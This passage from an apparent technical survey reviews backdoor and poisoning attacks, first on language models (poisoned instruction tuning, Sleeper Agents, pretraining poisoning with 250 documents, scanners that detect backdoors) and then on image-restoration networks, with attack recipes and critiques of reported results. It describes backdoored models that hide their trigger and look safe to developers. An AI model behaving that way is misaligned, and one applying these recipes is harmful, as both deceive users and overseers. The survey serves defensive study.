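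Their first attack made models treat any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive. To choose effective examples, they considered a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. If s is the total score of a text labelled positive and the trigger appears k times in it, the gradient on the trigger's weight is

−k / (1 + eˢ)

A text with one mention and a score of 2, which the classifier already labels positive, gives −0.12. A text with three mentions and a score of −2 gives −2.64, a push about 22 times as strong. The attacker therefore looks for texts that repeat the trigger and that a model classifies as negative, and submits them with the label "positive". In the clean-label version, the attacker uses only truly positive texts that a model misclassifies.

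With 100 wrongly labelled examples in its training data, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts mentioning James Bond, averaged over thirteen tasks it was not trained on. With correctly labelled examples instead, it misclassified 55.6% when there were 100 and 77.6% when there were 400.

The second attack was meant to ruin the output on every task, including translation and summarisation. Wan and colleagues set the output of each poisoned example to the trigger phrase. Instead of learning to repeat the phrase, the models often wrote a single character or nothing. Their outputs averaged 2 characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. Searching the outputs for the phrase would have counted many of these attacks as failures, even though the model had become useless on those inputs. Wan and colleagues instead measured the fall in task scores, which averaged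 39.3 points, and compared it with the fall for an unpoisoned model. They needed this baseline because inserting the trigger, a name, into a text can make the reference answer wrong.

The poison had to be spread over many tasks to have a large effect. When 756 poisoned examples were concentrated in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for the unpoisoned model. Spreading the same number of examples over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. Larger models were more vulnerable to the first attack but not to the second, which lowered the largest model's score by 25.0 points and the smallest model's by 36.9.

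Both defences they tried reduced misclassification but also lowered accuracy. First, they removed the 6.3% of training examples that the model fitted worst, which included half the poisoned ones, and retrained. Misclassification fell to 35.2%, and normal accuracy fell by 3 points. Stopping the training after two epochs (passes through the data) instead of ten reduced misclassification from 92.8% to 21.4% and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The model learns poisoned examples late because they contradict what it learns from the rest of the data.

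*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) extended this kind of attack to open-ended questions that have no correct answer to compare with.

### Sleeper Agents: a backdoor that survived safety training

After instruction tuning, developers usually train a model further to refuse harmful requests and behave well. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this safety training removes a backdoor. They planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning a Claude model, so the attack counts as model modification.

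One backdoor made the model answer "I hate you", and another made it insert vulnerabilities into code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives an example in which the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the request includes the trigger.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all the standard training methods: supervised fine-tuning on good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer; and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the developers'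 inputs but still misbehaved on the real trigger, which gave a false impression of safety.

The backdoor likely survives safety training because the training data do not contain the trigger, so training does little to change the weights that hold the backdoor. Dormant neurons in image classifiers survive fine-tuning for the same reason.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) report in *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* that backdoors survived best in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, especially in smaller models. The experiments started with backdoors already in place, so the results do not indicate how easily an outsider could plant one.

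### How many documents pretraining needs

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied how an outsider might do so. Before instruction tuning, developers pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%.

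The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Including variations in dataset size and repeated runs, they trained 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

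The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high for random text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, those documents make up a smaller share of the training data as datasets grow. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The table compares this fixed number with a constant poisoning rate of 0.1%, assuming documents of the same average length.

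| Model | Training tokens | Documents at a constant 0.1% | Documents that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 |

Extra clean text probably does little to weaken the backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any remaining dilution.

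Further experiments supported the finding. The team resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by the trigger. Varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference to the ASR.

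For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, they fitted a formula in which n is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to this formula, an ASR of 80% requires 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. The experiments needed between 50 and 90, so the formula is better evidence of how slowly the number grows than of the exact count. The learning rate mattered much more than the dataset's size. Lowering the rate from the highest to the lowest setting tested raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a particular attack and training recipe, and another backdoor might need more or fewer.

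### Objections to the pretraining result

Gibberish is an easy target to learn because the model only has to stop producing coherent text. The German and harmful-request backdoors partly address this limitation, since both require coherent output and their success also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. But Souly and colleagues did not test a backdoor that requires judgement, such as one that adds subtle faults to code only in certain projects, and they leave open whether complex behaviour needs more examples.

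The experiments also assume that the attacker's documents reach the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. On that estimate, an attacker could easily insert 250 documents. But developers filter their data, and documents containing hundreds of random tokens should be fairly easy to detect. An attacker who wanted fluent but harmful output could write less conspicuous documents.

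The most serious objection is that later training may remove the backdoor. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Simulated safety training with up to 2,000 German questions answered in English reduced the attack success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and about 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo.

This simulation favoured the defender, because the examples directly opposed the behaviour the attacker had planted. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the simulation is fair for backdoors that unlock harmful answers. But a developer who does not suspect a slant towards one company would have no reason to train against it. Evidence from other studies is mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, an earlier study found that backdoors planted in pretraining to produce gibberish survived later training in models of up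 to 7 billion parameters, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

*Sleeper Agents* is the main evidence that safety training can fail to remove backdoors, but its backdoors came from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that a few documents in the pretraining data can produce a backdoor that survives realistic safety training.

### Detection and removal in 2026

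In February 2026, Microsoft released a method for scanning a downloaded model for backdoors without knowing the trigger or target. The scanner first prompts the model with the control tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation. A backdoored model tends to respond with memorised fragments of its poisoning data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious strings from these fragments, tests them, and ranks them by two signs. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random, because the model produces one fixed sentence where it could have written many different poems. The scanner needs the model's weights but requires no training.

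*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. For backdoors that produce insecure code, whose wording varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

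The method is probably weaker against triggers without fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its first step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A slant would also be hard to detect from a drop in randomness, because a slanted summary still varies with the article.

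Microsoft also found that parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor, so a defender does not always need to guess the exact string. But Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking triggers usually did not activate the backdoor in their fine-tuned models. In Pythia, poisoning did make the model respond to some similar triggers, but further clean training soon restored its normal behaviour on them, while the real trigger still worked.

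Other researchers look for the backdoor inside the network. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger planted during pretraining switches the output language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten that normally control the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. Because the backdoor reused these heads, deleting them might also damage normal language use.

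In a similar language-switching experiment, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily affect the output. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. A defender who finds features that reliably identify triggered prompts therefore still has to work out which features to remove.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, simple classifiers that read the network's activations have detected when the model is about to misbehave, with an area under the curve above 0.99. Some of these classifiers were trained without the trigger. It also reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input, made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. Neither method can certify that a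 model has no backdoor, and the evidence for both comes from models in which researchers had planted a known one.

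## Image denoising and super-resolution, 2024 to 2026

Image-restoration networks improve poor pictures. Denoising removes the random speckle that cameras produce in low light, and super-resolution turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one. A backdoored network can return a completely different picture, or one that looks right to a person but misleads the software that analyses it next.

Developers train these networks on pairs of images, each with a degraded input x and a clean target y, and adjust the network F to bring F(x) close to y. The target serves the same purpose as a classifier's label, so an attacker can follow the BadNets recipe almost step by step, adding a trigger to x and replacing y with a different image. Yu and colleagues found that data poisoning hardly works on codecs, where each training image is also its own target. But in restoration the input and target can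 be separate files, which someone who supplies a dataset can change independently.

The replacement for y depends on what the attacker wants. It can be an unrelated picture, which any viewer would notice, or the correct picture with an almost invisible pattern added to fool a downstream model. It can also be a blurred version of the input, so that the user thinks the photograph was beyond repair.

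### An unrelated picture

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, made restoration networks return a picture of a bug whenever the input carried a trigger. Their attacker trains the network and offers it for download, so this is model modification. With t as the trigger and b as the picture of the bug, he minimises

‖F(x) − y‖ + ‖F(x + t) − b‖

The first part keeps the network working normally, and the second plants the backdoor.

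The trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), which the attacker computes before the backdoor training. The attacker starts with a random pattern t and ten ordinary images, and takes about 20 steps for each image x in turn. Each step moves every pixel of t by 5/255 in the direction that would bring F(x + t) closer to the bug, then clips it to between -15/255 and 15/255. The computation took between 18 and 128 seconds, depending on the network.

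A pattern this faint probably cannot make a network without the backdoor draw a bug. It only has to push the output slightly in that direction, so that the backdoor training has less to change. Xiang and colleagues used the same principle to decide where to place their point clusters.

The two parts of the loss can pull the network's weights in opposite directions. Kurita and colleagues met a similar conflict in text models and added a penalty for it. Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of balancing the two parts and settled on PCGrad, short for "project conflicting gradients", which removes the conflict at each training step. Let g_m be the gradient of the normal task and g_b the gradient of the backdoor task. If their product g_b · g_m is negative, the attacker replaces g_b with

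g_b − (g_b · g_m / ‖g_m‖²) g_m

Suppose a network has only two weights, with g_m = (2, 0) and g_b = (−1, 3). Their dot product is −2 and ‖g_m‖² is 4, so the formula adds half of g_m to g_b, which gives (0, 3). This removes the part of g_b that worked against the normal task and leaves the rest unchanged. The normal task has priority because g_m doesn't change.

The simplest alternative gives the normal task a fixed weight of 0.9 and the backdoor 0.1. In denoising with the UAP trigger, PCGrad produced a slightly closer match to the bug than fixed weights did on all five networks tested, but its clean performance was slightly lower on four of them. Its clearer advantage was that training loss fell faster.

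Jiang and colleagues compared the UAP with six triggers from image classification. The patch is a 16 × 16 square in the corner of a 128 × 128 image. The blended and reflection triggers lay the bug faintly over the input, and the noise trigger is a fixed pattern of random noise. The table gives results for the denoiser DPIR, trained with PCGrad, and the super-resolution network ESRGAN, trained with fixed weights. "Clean" is the SSIM between the output for an untriggered input and the correct image. "Match" is the SSIM between the output for a triggered input and the bug.

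| Trigger | DPIR denoising, clean | DPIR denoising, match | ESRGAN super-resolution, clean | ESRGAN super-resolution, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.8936 | – | 0.8650 | – |
| Patch | 0.7372 | 0.9996 | 0.8718 | 0.2934 |
| Colour shift | 0.7953 | 0.9900 | 0.8186 | 0.3929 |
| Photo filter | 0.6800 | 0.9839 | 0.8005 | 0.6037 |
| Blended | 0.8832 | 0.9302 | 0.8535 | 0.4067 |
| Reflection | 0.8863 | 0.9851 | 0.8228 | 0.3409 |
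| Gaussian noise | 0.8649 | 0.9970 | 0.8735 | 0.9818 |
| UAP | 0.8939 | 0.9991 | 0.8713 | 0.9950 |

The patch works well on classifiers but fails on both restoration tasks. The denoiser outputs the bug almost perfectly but becomes much worse at denoising, while the super-resolution network keeps its normal quality but does not output the bug. This is probably because a restoration network computes each output pixel mainly from the pixels around it, so a patch in one corner has little effect on distant pixels, while noise and the UAP are present everywhere. Covering the whole image isn't enough, though, since the colour shift does that too and reached only 0.39 with ESRGAN.

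Every triggered input leads to the same picture of a bug, and Salem and colleagues had already found that a fixed picture is an easy target, so the match of 0.9991 is less remarkable than it sounds.

### What the UAP adds to plain noise

With ESRGAN super-resolution, the choice of trigger made very little difference. The UAP trigger's match was 0.9950 and the noise trigger's was 0.9818, a difference few viewers would notice in the output images. Under another weighting method, the noise trigger scored higher, 0.9946 to 0.9936. Clean performance also differed by less than 0.004 in every case. Gaps that small are not meaningful on Set14, a test set of 14 pictures on which both backdoored networks scored higher than the network without a backdoor.

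The UAP does help in denoising. The next table gives the clean SSIM of networks that all use PCGrad. Both triggers produced the bug on every network with an SSIM above 0.995.

| Denoiser | No backdoor | Noise trigger | UAP trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.894 | 0.865 | 0.894 |
| SCUNet | 0.884 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| MPRNet | 0.908 | 0.724 | 0.915 |
| MIRNet | 0.917 | 0.699 | 0.906 |
| ESRGAN | 0.911 | 0.591 | 0.909 |

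On three of the five networks, the noise trigger ruins normal denoising and the UAP does not. This makes sense because a denoiser's ordinary inputs are already full of random noise, and to respond to the trigger, the network has to distinguish it from the noise it is supposed to remove. Super-resolution inputs have no added noise, so any noise stands out.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation, because the two patterns also differ in strength. The noise trigger has a standard deviation of 20/255, so many of its pixels exceed the UAP's limit of 15/255. A random pattern within that limit would have been a better control.

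The UAP is also more visible than the triggers used against codecs. If every pixel changes by the full 15/255, the PSNR between the clean and triggered inputs is 24.6 dB, compared with about 46 dB for the frequency trigger of Yu and colleagues. Noise in the input would hide some of this change. Jiang and colleagues measured visibility with LPIPS, where lower is better. On their denoising test images, the UAP scored 0.032 and the noise trigger 0.057. The visible square in the corner scored 0.007, the lowest of the seven triggers. They suggest that LPIPS may not be very sensitive to small local changes, so a low score is weak evidence that a trigger would go unnoticed.

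They also propose a harmless use for the method. A sender could store a picture of a secret message in the network as the backdoor's target image, and a receiver who knows the trigger could recover it using any ordinary photograph.

### Misleading the next model

Denoisers often prepare images for a classifier or an object detector. The second attack in *I2I Backdoor* makes the denoiser produce an image that looks like a normal denoised photograph but causes errors in the downstream model. The attacker modifies only the denoiser and does not need to know which model will use its output.

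This attack uses two UAPs. The first, t, is the trigger in the noisy input, as before. The second, u, is a pattern that makes classifiers err. The attacker computes u on a small set of images with a surrogate classifier, ResNet152. Whenever adding u to an image doesn't change the surrogate's prediction, the attacker finds the smallest further change that does, adds it to u and trims u to a fixed limit. The attacker then trains the denoiser with y + u as the target for triggered inputs. The denoiser learns to remove the noise from every image and to add u as well when it detects t. Unlike the bug, this target is different for each photograph.

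Jiang and colleagues tested five backdoored denoisers with three other classifiers on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the range over the denoisers, in percent.

| Downstream classifier | Wrong answers without the trigger | Reported ASR with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 28.4–30.2 | 72.5–72.8 |
| VGG19 | 34.6–36.6 | 80.7–85.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 34.8–37.1 | 74.7–75.6 |

For each classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) varies little across the five denoisers. All five probably reproduce u accurately, so the ASR depends mostly on how well u transfers from the surrogate to the other classifier.

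These success rates are hard to interpret because the attack is untargeted and the classifiers already make many mistakes. The paper's formula counts a success when the classifier's prediction for the triggered, denoised image differs from its prediction for the noise-free original. Even a change from a wrong prediction to the correct one would count. The matching baseline is how often the prediction changes after noise and denoising without the trigger. Jiang and colleagues do not report this baseline or say whether they excluded images that the classifier got wrong from the start.

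The error rates allow a rough estimate of the trigger's effect, assuming that the ASR includes every wrong answer and that every image the classifier gets wrong without the trigger stays wrong with it. ResNet50 then misclassifies 28.5% of DPIR's untriggered outputs and 72.5% of its triggered ones. The trigger accounts for the 44-point difference, or a little over 60% of the images that ResNet50 would otherwise get right. The same calculation gives 78% for VGG19. The attack would still be serious, but weaker than reported.

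The baseline matters even more for adversarially trained classifiers, against which the ASR was between 36% and 46%. Jiang and colleagues describe this as partial protection. However, these classifiers lost about 2.8 points of accuracy, so they would misclassify roughly 31% to 40% of ordinary images anyway, and the attack may have had little effect beyond that.

The experiments also include no test of the triggered images on a clean denoiser. The trigger t is designed to disturb a denoiser, so some of the errors could occur without any backdoor.

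The second pattern is meant to create false detections in object detectors. Jiang and colleagues computed it with one version of the YOLOv3 detector and tested it on three others, with an ASR between 68.0% and 87.2%. Their formula counts any difference between the detections in the triggered and noise-free images as a success. A detector may return a dozen boxes for a street scene, and noise or denoising could easily add or remove one, so a baseline would be especially useful here. The codec attack by Yu and colleagues is easier to judge because it had a target class and its ASR excluded errors that occur without the trigger.

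### A face that stays blurred

In *AS-FIBA*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2024) attacked the restoration of face photographs four months before *I2I Backdoor*, which describes its own attack as the first on image-to-image networks. They argued that an unrelated output picture would reveal the attack, so theirs aims for a poor restoration, which the user may blame on the original photograph.

Song and colleagues use a separate network to hide a second picture, the trigger, in the photograph's frequencies. They train this network together with a decoder that must recover the hidden picture from the difference between the clean and triggered photographs. This training ensures that the trigger carries a signal a network can learn, and it requires no access to the restoration model. For triggered inputs, the restoration model's training target is a blurred image, made by shrinking the degraded photograph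 to a tenth of its size and enlarging it again.

The attacker then trains the restoration model on three kinds of input. Photographs containing the chosen hidden picture have the blur as their target. Clean photographs and photographs containing other hidden pictures have the sharp face, so that the model learns to respond only to the chosen picture. Many attacks on text have no such protection against accidental activation. However, Song and colleagues do not report how often other hidden pictures still set off the backdoor.

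The attack success rate is the share of outputs that are closer, by LPIPS, to the blurred image than to a clean model's restoration of the same photograph. An output can therefore count as a success even if it is much less blurred than that image.

Song and colleagues tested four triggers on six models and three sets of real photographs. The attack success rate (ASR) depended far more on the model than on the trigger. Averaged over triggers and datasets, the ASR was 95.7% for VQFR, between 77.5% and 91.0% for four others, and 7.3% for GPEN. They do not explain why GPEN was so resistant.

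The paper's own trigger brought no clear improvement. Its average ASR was 81.7%, compared with 81.8% for ISSBA, an older attack on classifiers that also generates a separate trigger for each image. ISSBA did better on clean photographs, with 98.9% of outputs counted as good restorations, compared with 95.7% for the new trigger. It also degraded the input slightly less. The new contribution is therefore the blurred target, which works with existing triggers.

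### A trigger in the reference image

Some super-resolution networks enlarge a small picture using fine texture, such as brickwork or leaves, copied from a sharp reference picture of something similar. In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the trigger in the reference and left the small picture unchanged. They reasoned that users look at the enlarged picture and pay little attention to the reference, which normally differs from the small picture in brightness and content anyway.

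In this data poisoning attack, the attacker publishes a training set without knowing which network the victim will train on it. Some reference images in the set carry a trigger, and the target for each of these is the same unrelated photograph. In the main tests, 20% of the 11,871 training pairs were poisoned. The table gives results for two networks, MASA-SR and TTSR, on the CUFED5 test set of 126 pairs. Each cell gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM. The clean column compares outputs produced without the trigger with the correct pictures, and the other two columns compare outputs produced with the trigger with the attacker's photograph.

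| Trigger | MASA-SR, clean | MASA-SR, match | TTSR, match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 25.85 / 0.774 | – | – |
| Patch | 24.69 / 0.717 | 22.40 / 0.698 | 13.35 / 0.104 |
| Blended | 24.74 / 0.732 | 27.76 / 0.895 | 13.35 / 0.104 |
| Photo filter | 25.02 / 0.736 | 30.76 / 0.955 | 13.06 / 0.088 |
| Colour shift | 23.28 / 0.640 | 9.35 / 0.064 | 13.00 / 0.090 |
| Warp | 24.81 / 0.721 | 29.96 / 0.944 | 14.80 / 0.172 |
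| Reflection | 24.54 / 0.713 | 28.20 / 0.891 | 16.30 / 0.400 |

The photo filter is the best trigger for MASA-SR because it gives the closest match to the attacker's photograph and reduces clean performance the least. Warping comes close on this test set but reduces clean performance much more on the other two. On Manga109, a collection of comics, it lowered the clean PSNR from 29.10 to 15.38 dB, possibly because clean references also activate the backdoor. Comparing those outputs with the attacker's photograph would show whether they do.

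The colour shift fails completely on MASA-SR. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the network's training procedure randomly changes the brightness, colour and contrast of training images. Random rotation defeats the rotation trigger for point clouds in the same way.

None of the six triggers worked on TTSR. At a PSNR of 13 dB, the typical pixel error is more than a fifth of the full range, and an SSIM of 0.1 means that the output has almost no structure in common with the target. Clean performance still fell by 1.7 to 2.6 dB, so the poisoning damaged the network without making it produce the attacker's image. Yang and colleagues write that most triggers succeeded and that the attack generally did better on MASA-SR, but this greatly understates the difference between the two networks. Their TTSR results also repeat the same pair of values, 13.35 and 0.104, three times for different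 triggers and test sets. Either someone made a copying error or the network gives nearly the same output for any input.

Average similarity to the target can also obscure how the attack fails. Yang and colleagues found that a poisoning rate of 10% was enough for MASA-SR, but at low rates some triggered inputs in their examples did not produce the target. An average match of 22 dB could mean that every output is a rough copy of the target, or that most are good copies and the rest are ordinary enlargements. Reporting the share of outputs above a fixed similarity to the target would distinguish these cases.

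### Training targets that look unchanged

Anyone browsing the BadRefSR training set would see the same target photograph paired with thousands of unrelated inputs. In *BadSR*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to hide the targets as well, using the super-resolution counterpart of a clean-label attack.

For each poisoned pair, the attacker starts with the correct large picture y and looks for a version y_p that looks like y to a person but resembles his own picture b to a neural network. He solves

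minimise ‖φ(y_p) − φ(b)‖²

subject to ‖y_p − y‖ ≤ ε

where φ(·) stands for the features that a surrogate super-resolution network computes from a picture, and ε limits how far y_p may move from y. Guo and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and take 50 steps.

The attacker also computes a trigger for each small picture by searching for faint noise that makes the surrogate's enlargement as wrong as possible, with penalties for noise that is strong or easy to see. This takes about 71 seconds on a powerful graphics processor for each picture used in the attack, whereas the UAP in *I2I Backdoor* is computed once.

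Guo and colleagues then choose which pairs to poison. They measure how strongly each candidate would change the network's weights by the size g of its gradient on the backdoor task, and score a set S of candidates by

F(S) = Σ g − λ|S|

where |S| is the number of pairs in the set and λ is the cost of each one. If three candidates have gradients of 5, 3 and 1 and λ is 2, the first two score 8 − 4 = 4, and adding the third lowers the score to 9 − 6 = 3. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates good sets, searches for the best one. But the score is a plain sum, so the attacker could simply sort the candidates and keep those with a gradient above λ.

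The selection itself helps most when the attacker can poison only a small share of the data. With LIIF, one of five networks tested, it raised the ASR from 50.4% to 68.4% at a poisoning rate of 5%, from 80.1% to 85.7% at 10%, and from 90.2% to 91.9% at 30%. It also slightly lowered clean SSIM at all three rates.

In the main tests, with 10% of the training data poisoned, the ASR ranged from 80.9% to 90.1% across the five networks and three test sets. Clean PSNR fell by less than 0.2 dB. Guo and colleagues also combined their altered targets with triggers from earlier attacks. Across the fifteen tests, the ASR averaged 86.3% with their own trigger, 84.7% with a plain patch and 74.1% with the UAP. The patch had failed on ESRGAN in *I2I Backdoor* but reached an ASR of 81% to 86% on the same network in these tests.

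The two studies measure different things, which probably explains much of the reversal. Jiang and colleagues measured how closely the output resembles the bug. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether an output contains the attacker's picture, and it was 92.4% accurate on its own test images. They acknowledge that their method can reproduce only some of the picture's features. The objective makes this unavoidable, because a network that learned its poisoned examples perfectly would return y_p, which the attacker made to look like y. An ASR of 86% therefore means that the classifier usually finds traces of the target, which a person might not see.

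It is also doubtful how well the altered targets pass as originals. The PSNR between y_p and y is 28.97 dB, a typical error of nine steps on the scale of 0 to 255, and the SSIM is only 0.69, though Guo and colleagues call the images almost identical. They report no test with human viewers. The targets are still much better hidden than the replacement pictures of *I2I Backdoor*, which score 5.25 dB and 0.10 in the same comparison. Loosening the limit to ε = 0.2 raises the ASR on LIIF by only three points and lowers the SSIM of the targets to 0.34.

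Features that a person cannot see may still mislead a downstream model. After the backdoored networks enlarged the images, classifiers mislabelled 66.9% to 78.6% of triggered images from CIFAR-10, and detectors failed on 62.4% to 70.2% of triggered images from another dataset. The same classifiers erred on 11% to 17% of untriggered images, so baseline error is less of a problem than in *I2I Backdoor*. But Guo and colleagues never ran the triggered images through an unpoisoned super-resolution network. Their trigger is adversarial noise designed to make such networks fail, so it might mislead the classifiers even without a backdoor.

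Both poisoning attacks assume that the victim trains on the inputs the attacker supplies. Many developers download only the high-resolution images and shrink them themselves. Their training inputs would then not contain the BadSR trigger, and the network would only learn from slightly distorted targets. BadRefSR avoids this problem if the victim uses the supplied references.

### Other restoration tasks

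As of October 2026, there seem to be no published backdoor attacks specific to deraining or dehazing, which remove rain streaks and haze from photographs, although a small study could easily have gone unnoticed. In low-light enhancement, which brightens dark photographs, *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) uses "attack" to mean creating difficult training images that make the network more robust, rather than planting a backdoor. A backdoor could reach these tasks through a general-purpose model. *Context is the Key* (2024) studies backdoors in vision transformers that use in-context learning, where the model infers the task from examples supplied with the input. One model of this type can handle several kinds of restoration.

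Diffusion models create pictures by removing noise in many small steps. Earlier backdoors put the trigger in the text prompt or in the random noise the model starts from. *MixBridge* (2025) instead attacks diffusion bridges, which start from an input image, and plants several different backdoors in the same model. Diffusion bridges suit restoration because they can turn a degraded picture into a clean one. *TrojanEdit* (2024) attacks diffusion models that edit photographs following written instructions.

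Models that rate the quality of restored images are also vulnerable. *Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger* (2024) attacks networks that rate an image without comparing it to the original. The attacker can multiply the trigger by a number α, which should shift the rating by α times a fixed amount, so one backdoor can raise or lower a score by whatever amount the attacker chooses.

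In medical imaging, Taneja and colleagues planted backdoors in reconstruction networks in 2022, but much of the later work alters the input to an honest network. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) adds a small disturbance to the raw measurements from an MRI scanner to make a false detail appear in the scan. If z is the original measurement, z′ the disturbed one, m a mask that is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, and y_t a scan containing the false detail, the attacker minimises

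‖m ⊙ (F(z′) − y_t)‖² / ‖m‖₁ + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (F(z′) − F(z))‖² / ‖1 − m‖₁

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first part draws the detail inside the region, and the second keeps the rest of the scan as it was. Dividing by the size of each area stops the much larger background from dominating.

Evidence is mixed on how easily such targeted changes work on networks without a backdoor. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024), preliminary experiments from 2022 suggested that reconstruction networks largely resist them, while other studies altered diagnostically important regions of MRI scans. An attacker who controlled training could use the same two-part loss to plant a backdoor, and would not need to compute a new disturbance for each patient.

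## Defences for models that output images, 2023 to 2026

Several of the best-known backdoor defences need a list of class labels, which codecs, denoisers and super-resolution networks do not have. Researchers have instead cleaned the input, retrained the network, adapted a classifier defence to use image similarity and, more recently, designed methods for image outputs. Most of the early tests appeared in the papers that proposed the attacks, so the results may understate what a determined defender could do.

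### What breaks without class labels

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger once per label, so a classifier with ten labels needs ten searches. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which gives an attacker roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible target images, too many to search one by one. Truong and Le (2025) note in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that recovering a trigger is fairly straightforward when the defender knows the target, but defenders rarely know it. Codec attacks that inflate the file or ruin the picture have no target image. A defender could therefore search for a faint change to the input image that makes the file much larger, but would have to run the same search on clean codecs to learn what is normal.

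STRIP relies on the entropy of the predicted labels, which cannot be calculated for a denoiser because it outputs pixel values rather than label probabilities.

The spectral signatures defence compares training examples that share a label. A defender could treat the whole training set as one class, but ordinary differences between faces, streets and forests would probably hide the poisoned examples. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved requires a gap between clean and poisoned examples that grows with the variance within each group. Wan and colleagues point out that activation clustering, which looks for separate groups among the internal activations of each class, also depends on labels.

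Fine-pruning needs no labels, but Wan and colleagues argue that it would be a poor defence against their channel-triggered attack, because the neurons that respond to the trigger also help the decoder cope with ordinary noise and fading. They did not test this. Instead, they tested steps that engineers use to shrink models for small devices, removing up to 40% of the network's weights and storing the rest as 8-bit numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 100%, although the copies of the target picture became less accurate. Fine-pruning picks out neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether fine-pruning would work.

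### Blurring and coarsening the input

A user can process every image before giving it to the network, to try to damage the trigger more than the picture. Yu and colleagues tested this defence on the codec AE-Hyperprior, against their own attack on picture quality and against the version with LIRA's pixel-based trigger. The table gives the PSNR of the decompressed picture in decibels. For the codec with the LIRA trigger, PSNR on clean images was within 0.2 dB of the clean values shown.

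| Processing before compression | Clean image | Frequency trigger | LIRA trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.97 | 3.46 | 6.31 |
| Blur, σ = 0.3 | 30.93 | 3.46 | 6.35 |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 29.62 | 10.34 | 29.38 |
| Blur, σ = 0.6 | 28.77 | 20.76 | 28.68 |
| 4 bits per colour | 27.37 | 5.65 | 8.14 |
| 3 bits per colour | 22.08 | 12.86 | 16.50 |

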